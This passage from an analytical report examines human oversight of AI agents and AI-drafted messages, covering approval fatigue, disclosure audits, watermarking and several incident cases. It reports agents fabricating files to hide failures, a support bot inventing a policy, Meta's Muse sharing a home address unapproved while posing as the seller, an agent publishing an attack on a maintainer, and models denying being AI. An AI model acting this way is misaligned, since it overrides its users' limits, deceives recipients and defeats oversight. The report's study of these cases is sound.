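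Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for patterns that help explain why people approve requests. People may have stopped reading if they spend less and less time on each request but approve just as many, if they take no longer over a complicated request than a simple one, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are only suggestive, since experienced users also get faster. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, an employee who knows that her employer times her approvals can leave a request open while she does something else.

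To support these checks, an agent's log needs to include the text the user saw, the text the agent sent, the recipient and how long the approval request was on screen. For a message sent without approval, it also needs to include the permission that allowed it. The agent's summary can't replace this log, because an agent might report that it had followed up on an unpaid invoice when its email had bounced. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources, and they recommend comparing summaries with the raw record of actions.

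### How developers supervise agents

Software developers have used agents at work for longer than most people have. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, agreed on a plan with it, and divided large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. One put files on a "deny list" so that the agent could not delete them, but another used the default settings.

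The developers rarely watched an agent at work. At most, they glanced at its log or noticed that it was taking unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't work, so they stopped it and started again. Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code, which they did more or less thoroughly depending on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

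Reviewing the agent's code was harder than users might have expected, because they hadn't written it. One user spent a long time trying to change a font size. Each time users asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They therefore took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

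The interviews recorded what experienced users at well-resourced companies said they did. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to have more difficulty. Agents have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so some complaints, such as agents losing track after half an hour, may no longer apply. The difficulty of checking someone else's work is likely to last longer.

### The case that approval wears people down

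Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. An agent produces more plans, actions and text than its user can follow, and it repeatedly prompts her for permission to continue. She begins to approve requests without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses practice and becomes worse at recognising mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

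If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agent on them, the agent could learn to produce whatever tired people approve. For email, that might mean short, confident summaries that leave out the awkward details.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Automation researchers have documented fading attention for decades, and the developers' shortcuts are consistent with their findings. The evidence on lost skills from AI use is newer and includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. The training loop is a possibility, but Mitchell and colleagues have not shown that it occurs in any product. None of this research measures how often people who approve emails make errors.

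They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. That difference holds for complex tasks, but a single email about an invoice is much easier to judge than a twenty-step plan, so approval may work better for correspondence than for coding as long as the requests are few.

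### What carries over to correspondence

| Developers' practice | Equivalent for email | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden actions | Blocked recipients, attachments or promises | A promise is harder for software to recognise than a file deletion |
| Small tasks | One email or one short exchange per task | A later reply can reopen the question |
| Automated tests | Comparing names, amounts and dates with records | Tone and unforeseen omissions escape the comparison |
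| Review of finished code | Review of emails waiting in the outbox | Review after sending comes too late for that recipient |

The most important difference is in the last row. Developers usually review code after the agent has finished but before customers depend on it, and they can often restore the previous version. An email takes effect when someone reads it, and by the time a correction arrives, the recipient may already have paid the wrong account or taken a tablet they shouldn't have. Correspondence therefore needs a waiting stage before it is sent, like the one code already has before release.

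Almost anyone can read an email, while checking code takes training, but the user may still lack the background to review one. If her agent has exchanged ten messages with a supplier and asks her to approve the eleventh, she can judge the wording but may not know what the agent conceded in the fourth. Like the developer with the font size, she is reviewing a history that she didn't create. The approval screen should therefore list earlier commitments beside the new text.

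### Approving every message or setting limits

A person who approves every message can stop any error before it reaches the recipient. This suits an agent that sends five emails a day. At 50 a day, checking each email carefully for 30 seconds takes 25 minutes, and the user has to stay attentive even though nearly all of them are fine.

Setting limits in advance reduces the number of messages the user has to review. The agent might send routine reminders alone but ask before it writes to a new recipient, mentions money, attaches a file or gives health information. Mitchell and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. Its weakness is that the user doesn't see errors in messages treated as routine before they are sent.

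The same kind of calculation as for selective review in a clinic shows when limits are better. Suppose that the 50 emails contain one serious error a day on average, and that a user who approves all of them misses 80% of the errors. Recipients then get 0.8 errors a day. If she sees only the ten riskiest emails, she may read them properly and miss just 30%. Let *s* be the share of serious errors that fall among those ten:

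*errors sent per day = (1 − s) + 0.30s = 1 − 0.70s*

This is lower than 0.8 if *s* is above about 29%. Recipients get 0.58 serious errors a day if the ten emails contain 60% of the serious errors, and 0.86 if they contain only 20%. The miss rates are invented, but the example shows that before claiming that fewer approvals make its agent safer, a company would have to measure how well its rules select the dangerous messages and whether people read more carefully when they receive fewer requests.

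As a compromise, the agent could hold the day's less urgent emails until four o'clock and present them together. The user would be interrupted less often and could compare the emails, noticing, for example, that two customers are being offered different prices for the same job. Urgent messages couldn't wait for the batch, and a single "approve all" button would encourage the user to approve emails without reading them.

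Reviewing a sample of messages after they are sent protects individual recipients the least, but it is the only one of these methods that can reveal errors in messages nobody saw beforehand. It works best for frequent, low-stakes messages, where a mistake is easy to correct and the same fault is likely to recur, and is poorly suited to a clinic's advice on medicines.

Organisations can combine these methods and give the sampling to someone other than the person who approved the messages. They can also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and reward people for catching errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A freelancer who uses an agent to send invoices has no colleague to take over the reviewing, and she benefits when the emails go out quickly. She depends much more on the provider's default settings, particularly if she leaves them unchanged, as one of the developers did.

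Limits can also change as evidence accumulates. A user might start by approving every payment reminder, then let the agent send them alone once enough have proved correct. Fifty-nine reminders in a row without a serious error would support a serious error rate below 5%, by the same calculation as for planted errors. The user's approvals are poor evidence that the reminders were correct, because she may have clicked through them, so someone should compare the reminders with the invoices. The count should restart after a major update to the agent, since the earlier reminders came from a different system.

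## Audits and surveys of whether organisations comply

Outsiders can't read private messages, such as those in a clinic's inbox, so most audits examine text that organisations publish or products that anyone can try. These audits mostly show whether a notice is visible, and seldom show whether a competent person checked the message.

### AI-written articles in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examines 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 9.1% of the articles, labelling 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, which means that it attributed some passages to a person and others to AI.

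The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had a policy that allowed it, and two prohibited it. Because only seven articles carried a disclosure, at least five of the 12 newspapers that allowed AI ran a flagged article without one. The two newspapers that prohibited AI also each ran a flagged article, although a flag doesn't prove that a reporter broke the rule.

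AI use was much less common at large newspapers. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at those with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, which probably have fewer editors to write and enforce a policy.

Leaving out a notice broke no disclosure law like the EU's, and even the AI Act would exempt an article that an editor had properly reviewed. Probably few of these articles would have qualified for that exemption. Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and five of those labelled human-written. An editor who had checked the facts should have caught many of these errors. The two groups may differ in subject and newsroom size, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

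### How detector error changes the counts

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human text, and it misses some AI text. The share it flags therefore depends on both:

*flagged share = catch rate × AI share + false alarm rate × human share*

Pangram's maker reports a false alarm rate of 0.001% on news, and an independent test found a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tested the detector themselves on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 170 (1%) of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms.

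The 9% figure would be much less reliable with a less accurate detector. If the false alarm rate were 2.5%, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong, and the true share of articles with AI text would be nearer 7%. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% but the detector caught only 80% of AI text, the true share would be about 11%.

The audit team includes staff of Pangram's maker, so it is useful to compare the results with another detector's. On a test set of 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78.4% of its "AI" labels. The researchers think the two products treat mixed text differently. If these agreement rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of articles, close to Pangram's total, but some of the flagged articles would be different. This is a good reason not to accuse an individual reporter based on one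 detector.

The finding on disclosure is more robust than the estimate of AI use. If a quarter of the 200 flagged articles were human-written, seven disclosures out of the remaining 150 would still be under 5%. A more serious objection is that some of the AI use may not have needed a disclosure notice. A detector's result doesn't show whether a reporter asked AI to write a paragraph or only to polish it, and about 43% of the flagged articles were mixed. If the sample of 200 had the same share of mixed articles, no mixed article needed a notice, and all seven disclosures were in the rest, the disclosure rate would be about 6%.

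### Journals that require disclosure

Scientific journals usually have a public rule to follow, unlike most of the newspapers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked at 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% (3,556) required authors to disclose AI help with writing in January 2025. Nearly 800 more had such a rule by October. The rule is almost universal in some fields. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 journals require disclosure, and *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found that 79 of the 84 journals that mention AI require it.

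Authors rarely follow these rules. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI writing help. The 0.1% is a share of all the papers, including those whose authors used no AI, so it isn't comparable with the newspaper result. He and Bu also estimated that the share of text written by AI in the first quarter of 2025 was about 40 times the share of papers with a disclosure. This implies that roughly 2.5% of the authors who used AI disclosed it, compared with 3.5% for the newspapers.

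The ratio is rough because it compares a share of text with a share of papers. If many authors used AI for a few sentences each, more of them should have disclosed it than the ratio suggests. But He and Bu may have missed some disclosures, because they searched only the methods and acknowledgements, while some journals ask for the statement just before the reference list, in a cover letter or in the submission system. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of one ophthalmology journal, used the journal's own declaration statements and found a disclosure in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) published between January 2024 and May 2026.

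A publisher can check its own submissions more directly. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) analysed manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research from 2021 to 2024. According to a Nature report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024 probably contained AI text. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher made disclosure a condition of submission. That rate is low, but it may be several times the rate in He and Bu's data. Authors probably comply more often with a requirement they see while submitting than with a policy on a journal's website.

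He and Bu found that AI text grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. Nearly all the policies permit AI writing, so this doesn't show that they failed. It is more worrying that authors seem to have disclosed AI use no more often where a rule required it. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed it appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of journals had one. This evidence is weak, because there are only 76 papers and no dates for when each journal adopted its rule, but it gives no sign that the rules made a difference.

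Surveys show that some researchers deliberately do not disclose their use of AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 Nature survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of those in mid-career admitted that they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done this but would be willing to. He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure which uses they need to disclose and fear that disclosure would harm their reputation. The experiments on trust partly justify that fear.

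### Statements from companies and the United Nations

Press releases are closer to the messages that organisations send to customers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, studied 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from the United Nations, up to September 2024. Their method estimates the AI share of a whole collection of texts and doesn't classify individual texts. AI accounted for about 24% of the text on the distribution service Newswire, about 16% on the larger PRNewswire and nearly 14% in the United Nations releases.

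Before ChatGPT was released, the same method wrongly attributed 2% to 3% of corporate press-release text to AI. If that error rate stayed constant, the true share of AI text on Newswire was about 21% or 22%. Growth flattened during 2024, either because the companies that wanted to use AI were already using it or because newer models write text that is harder to detect.

Liang and colleagues measured AI use in press releases but did not check whether the releases were labelled. An auditor could check a sample for labels, but in the EU a missing label would be weak evidence of non-compliance, because a reader can't tell whether the exemption for reviewed text applies.

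### Whether chatbots admit to being AI

A chatbot is easier to audit than a press release, because anyone can ask it whether it is human. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, does this with questions collected from the public. The researchers gave 784 people in 49 countries a situation, such as a chat with a bank's customer service, and asked what they would say to find out whether a person was answering. They then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models instructed to play such a role. The instructions didn't mention disclosure.

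Text models acknowledged being AI in 8% to 92% of cases, and speech models in 10% to 57%. Models from the same company could differ as much as models from rival companies. For example, GPT-4o disclosed that it was AI 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. The wording of the question explained more of the variation between text replies (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). An inspector who asks only one question could therefore easily reach the wrong conclusion.

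A company can also switch the behaviour off. The researchers gave the three best text models and the three best speech models different instructions:

| Instruction to the model | Share of replies that admitted to being AI |
|---|---|
| None | 75% to 91% |
| A role, such as a customer service agent | 52% to 78% |
| "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, found a similar drop in 16 open-weight models. With neutral instructions, they acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of replies to questions about their knowledge and its limits. When Diep told them to act as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years' experience, the rate fell to 24%, and some described medical training they had never had. The instruction encouraged such answers, but a clinic might write a similar one to make its chatbot sound like a doctor.

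Diep also found that adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. The more general "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. A deployer can add the more specific sentence in a minute but would still have to test the result, because a third of the replies lacked the disclosure even with it.

These experiments tested models in invented roles, and a company's live chatbot may do better or worse. A parcel company could still inform its customers with a clear banner above the chat if the model dodges questions about whether it is an AI, although the European Commission expects a truthful answer as well. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue for building the answer into the model because a company that deploys it can leave the banner out. But a model that answers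 truthfully only when asked can't replace the banner. In *RealityTest*, people asked directly in only 31% of the messages they wrote, and made no explicit attempt to find out in 37%.

The same researchers surveyed 503 people in the UK, where the AI Act doesn't apply to services for local customers. Of these, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. Some may have overlooked a notice.

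Companies can check their own products much faster. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes an internal audit of one firm's chat feature. The auditors found three existing signals that the feature used AI: a name that alluded to a well-known chatbot, a common AI icon, and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. They recorded these as evidence of compliance, and the audit took about two hours. The opening message would probably satisfy the Commission, but the name and icon might not be enough by themselves. The audit checked only what appeared on the screen, so it can't show how many users notice or understand the message.

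### Marks in images and text

Outside researchers first checked for machine-readable marking in images, because they can inspect an image file for many kinds of mark. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig made at least two images with each of 50 widely used generators, searched the files for marks and read the providers' documentation. They found marking in 19 systems, five of which marked only some of their images.

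Eight out of 10 companies that had trained their own model marked their images, compared with 11 out of 40 others, many of which had built an app on someone else's model. The mark often got lost between the model and the app. The EU duty did not yet apply, so the audit shows how much providers still had to do to comply but does not measure violations.

This problem may affect text watermarks less, because the model adds the mark as it chooses each word. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced such a watermark in August 2026 for all text from Claude models released after the duty began. Users can't turn it off. Google has used the underlying method, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024.

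As of September 2026, nobody outside the two companies could test whether these watermarks worked as described. The detector needs a secret key, and Anthropic had not yet released the detection service it had promised. Outsiders could confirm only one of Anthropic's main assurances, that the watermark adds no hidden characters and no extra length. They couldn't confirm that it carries no identifying information, which matters to a clinic that writes to patients about their health. A company that used a separate key for each customer could trace a text by trying the keys, and no external test would reveal this.

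Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's published watermarking code on two open-weight models. On ordinary prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random starting point did. On computer code, the detector did little better than chance, because code leaves the model few words to choose between. Short factual answers also leave few choices, so "Yes, we're open on Monday" may carry hardly any signal.

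Even with a working detector, an auditor would struggle to prove that a provider had failed to mark an email. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) points out that ordinary edits weaken the statistical evidence, that a determined person can remove any watermark, and that human text may resemble marked text. A missing mark could mean that the provider added none, that the doctor rewrote the draft, or that she wrote the email without one. The presence of a mark also proves little about whether a person reviewed the email. Anthropic acknowledges that text written by a person also carries the mark if Claude edited it.

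### What developers of agents publish

The broadest check on AI agents that send messages is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved.

| Feature | Agents with documentation of it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
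| A detailed record of its actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| Approval for high-risk steps in a browser, such as payments | 4 |
| Approval for file edits and commands | 3 |
| Telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | At most 9 |

The last row matters most to a recipient. Platforms that let companies build their own agents generally leave disclosure to those companies. A platform that counts as the provider under Article 50 can't use its terms of use to pass its own disclosure duty to them. The provider may be harder to identify when a company assembles an agent from a platform's parts and puts its own name on it.

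Approval can also depend on how an agent starts. HubSpot's Breeze agents ask for approval by default when a company sets them up, but agents that an event triggers can act in the background without it. At least six of the 13 business platforms in the index can run agents this way, for example when a new email arrives. A customer who writes to a company that uses such an agent may get a reply that no employee approved, even if the product's brochure accurately mentions approval.

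Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and 23 of the 30 agents had no documented outside testing. An empty entry may mean that the developer did nothing or that it published nothing. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and four offered substantive comments, so most gaps remain unexplained. The index also predates the EU duty and the newest agents, including OpenAI's dots.

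### Checks since 2 August 2026

The EU's AI transparency rules are now enforceable, as Dent (2026) reported in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* the day after they took effect. Their effect depends on what national authorities can prove. A missing chatbot notice is easy to prove, since an inspector needs little more than a screenshot. Checking whether text is properly marked is much harder. Nemecek and colleagues argue that it requires accredited auditors with access to a company's keys and detector settings, and that the institutions for this don't exist yet. If authorities begin with the cases they can prove most easily, they will pursue missing notices long before weak watermarks or careless review.

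*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), an early study, searched Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, up to 3 September 2026. It found 1,394 English-language description pages that mention the AI Act. On 1,128 of them (81%), the mention was mainly a short statement about compliance and who is responsible for it, with no explanation of how to comply. A small firm that builds a drafting assistant on such a model might be told only that "the deployer must ensure compliance".

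The study can't show how many developers comply, because some may document what the law requires without naming it, and others may name it and do nothing more. The count also came only a month after the duties began.

### Private messages and promises of review

Studies of published text and public chatbots do not cover the most common case in health care, in which a doctor sends a patient a private reply based on an AI draft. Research on hospital tools has mostly measured other things. Hu and colleagues list accuracy, empathy, length, time and utilisation among the outcomes of their 23 studies, but not whether the clinic told its patients about the AI. Even Cavalier's survey on notices, one of the 23, did not measure how many patients receive one.

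Public registers provide limited evidence of whether government offices comply. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the US federal inventories of AI uses rely on public bodies to describe their own systems. An entry stating that an official reviews every letter is evidence of a policy, but doesn't establish that officials follow it. Among journal authors, practice can differ widely from the rules on disclosure, even though outsiders can check the published papers.

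Questionnaires to hospitals or communication departments have the same limit, because managers can report a written policy or a training course but seldom watch staff read the drafts. When mid-career researchers were asked about their own conduct, 17% admitted to hiding AI use, and even that figure may be too low.

California's AB 3030 would be especially hard to audit from outside, because a patient who gets an email without a disclaimer can't tell whether AI drafted it or whether a licensed provider reviewed the draft. An auditor would need the clinic's logs to see whether there was an AI draft and who opened it. A practical audit could start with clinics that agree to share their logs, draw a few hundred messages without a disclaimer, discard those that AI didn't draft, and count how many of the rest a licensed provider opened before they were sent. This would measure compliance with the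 disclaimer rule only loosely, because a provider can open a draft without reading it.

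## Failures, complaints and court rulings

Complaints and lawsuits make private messages public, which outside audits seldom do. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the reduced fare within days, and got no refund.

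Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the dispute for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. **Duty of care.** The airline owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. **A misleading statement.** An Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot's answer contained "misleading words".
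3. **Negligence.** The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its agents or representatives gave, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it.

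The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, so in theory the customer could have checked it. Rivers held that customers don't have to compare one part of a website with another. A company therefore can't rely on a source link to make the recipient responsible for checking the answer. Most people in Kim's experiment never opened a source link.

The tribunal awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Rivers mistakenly lowered Moffatt's correct figure for the price difference by $10 and added up one of the reduced fares $10 too high. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.

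The decision carries limited legal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level ruling with rather superficial analysis, and Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court. Barry Sookman's blog (2024) describes it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision also leaves two defences open. A company might do better than Air Canada if it regularly compared its chatbot's answers with its policies, or if it produced a clear contract term. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers never had to define what reasonable care would involve, and the airline relied on its contract terms without supplying them. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada employee had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

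### A support bot that invented a policy

Air Canada's chatbot misstated an existing policy, whereas the support bot at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, made one up. In April 2025, Cursor customers found that switching devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" that described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, according to eWeek. Fortune reported that there was no such rule and that no person was behind the email.

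The story spread among programmers, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell acknowledged the error on Reddit and later wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company now labelled AI replies to support emails.

Article 50 would now require such a notice in the EU, and a human name like "Sam" is the kind of persona the Commission warns about. But a labelled email could have contained the same false rule, because there was no check on the content. The software could have let the bot state only rules that appeared in the company's written policies and passed other questions to an employee, who might also have noticed that several customers had the same unexplained problem. The invented policy made an apparent fault look intentional, so customers had less reason to keep reporting it.

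### An agent that gave out its user's address

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises The Guardian's September report on Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto who had let Meta's agent Muse send messages but had not agreed to everything it sent. Robb had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. When a buyer named Usman asked about it, Muse agreed on a price and gave him Robb's home address. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there, and Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman left after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology, apparently also from Muse, with the excuse that Robb had "got tied up".

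*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's response that Muse usually asks for permission. According to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), Robb had a standing setting that allowed replies to Marketplace messages, but he expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited. He says he entered the address as the pickup location but never agreed to let Muse give it to buyers.

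The danger came from what the messages contained, but the setting only gave permission for a channel. An agent can safely answer "is it still available?" many times a day, but sharing a home address or promising that the seller will be at home should require separate approval. That would have added perhaps one confirmation prompt per sale, too few to cause much approval fatigue.

The agent also didn't disclose that it was an AI, and Usman thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. If he had known, he could have asked for Robb's own confirmation before setting out. The EU guidelines would require the agent to identify itself and its user, but they don't cover a sale in Toronto.

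Muse later produced the sentence "I never asked for consent", but a log of Robb's settings and the messages sent under them would be better evidence of what happened. Robb discussed the case with Meta's David Singleton. Neither Robb nor Usman appears to have gone to court.

### An agent told not to ask

The person behind an AI agent called MJ Rathbun had deliberately given up reviewing its work. In February 2026, the agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words that attacked him and contained obvious factual errors.

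The operator later came forward anonymously in a statement reproduced in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and afterwards told the agent only that it "should act more professional". The agent ran for six more days. The operator eventually apologised, according to The Decoder, and the agent stopped after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

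No outsider can confirm this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. But even by the operator's own account, the lack of review was deliberate. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

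### Police reports without their drafts

Draft One, sold by the American body-camera maker Axon, turns the audio of an incident into a draft police report. It has far more formal review than any of the systems above. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes these steps:

- The draft contains marked gaps, and the officer can't submit the report until they are gone.
- A department can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete.
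- A department can require or recommend that the officer change 10% to 40% of the words.
- The officer must type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it is accurate.

By default, the tool is also unavailable for felonies and incidents with an arrest, though a department can change this.

These controls make it harder to submit a draft without opening it, but they are poor tests of whether the officer checked the facts. An officer who only skims the report will notice an absurd sentence about squirrels but can miss a misheard "yes", which reads like the rest of the text. The software also blocks submission until the absurd sentences are removed, so it doesn't measure how often officers miss them. The editing rule has the same weakness as edit distance. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet a 10% threshold in a 400-word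 draft by moving one 40-word paragraph.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, examined public records and Axon's manuals in 2025 and objected that Axon's Draft One software didn't save its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, nobody could tell which words the software had written. An Axon product manager, quoted by the EFF, said this was "by design" because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. A bug had also let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

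The harm here is less direct than in the other cases. If a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture, a defence lawyer can't find out whether the officer saw it or the software inferred it from the audio. The EFF opposes all police use of such tools, so its claim that Axon built the product to avoid scrutiny warrants some caution. But the manager's remark supports the narrower claim that Axon chose not to keep the drafts.

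Axon replied that officers "remain fully responsible" for their reports, and that Draft One follows existing practice, in which police save only the final version (statement in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). The EFF had already rejected this comparison because an officer revising their own text is the only author, whereas a Draft One report has two sources that a court may need to tell apart. The EFF has the better argument, because a court can't ask the software why it wrote a sentence, as it could ask an officer.

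California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law is now *Penal Code section 13663*. A police report written wholly or partly with AI must identify the program, carry a prescribed notice, and include the officer's signature confirming that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on. Utah also requires a notice and a certification of accuracy, according to the EFF, but California went further by requiring agencies to keep the draft.

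Citing new legislation, Axon then announced a feature that stores original drafts. The setting is off by default, so a department in California has to turn it on. With the draft, the final report and the recording, an independent reviewer could count the errors an officer corrected and the ones the officer missed.

The law requires agencies to keep only the first draft, although an officer can discard it and generate another. Axon also doesn't store the extra details that officers can dictate or type before the software writes the draft. If the draft contains something that isn't on the recording, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the officer supplied it or the model made it up.

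### Whether oversight makes the reviewer a scapegoat

Axon tells officers in its guide that careful review is "YOUR responsibility", and the audit log records their signature as a "liability disclosure". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

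The argument is that an employer and a software company decide how many drafts a reviewer checks, how long they have and what they can see. Some errors will then predictably get through, as they did in Biro's simulation. When one causes harm, only the reviewer's name is in the log. The organisation can discipline the reviewer and leave the system unchanged, so the next reviewer makes the same mistake.

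When a department creates a new user role in Draft One, people with that role can by default read transcripts and generate drafts but can't view the video. Unless an administrator changes this, someone could have to vouch for a report without being able to watch the video.

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows how an organisation can shift attention from an AI agent to the people who act on its advice. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without approval, according to The Information. An employee followed the incorrect advice and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1* reports that, according to a Meta spokesperson, the agent had only posted inaccurate guidance and later human changes caused the exposure. That may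 be literally true, but the employee would not have seen the advice if the agent had waited for approval.

The reply to the scapegoat argument is that someone must be answerable. If reviewers bore no responsibility, they would have less reason to read carefully. Some reviewers also know things that nobody else does. A police officer who was at the scene, for example, can tell when the software has misunderstood a remark. In the Rathbun case, nobody was answerable because the operator stayed anonymous, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The Decoder also reports that Shambaugh had warned of agents that separate actions from their consequences.

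The two positions are compatible because an organisation can be answerable to the recipient even when someone else is at fault. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt regardless of which employee or supplier had set up the chatbot badly. An organisation can compensate the recipient first and then ask whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to catch the error. It is fair to hold the reviewer responsible if she had all three and didn't read the draft, but if she lacked any of them, the fault lies with whoever designed the review.

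### How liability falls on provider, deployer and reviewer

| | What they control | How liability can reach them | What makes a claim difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
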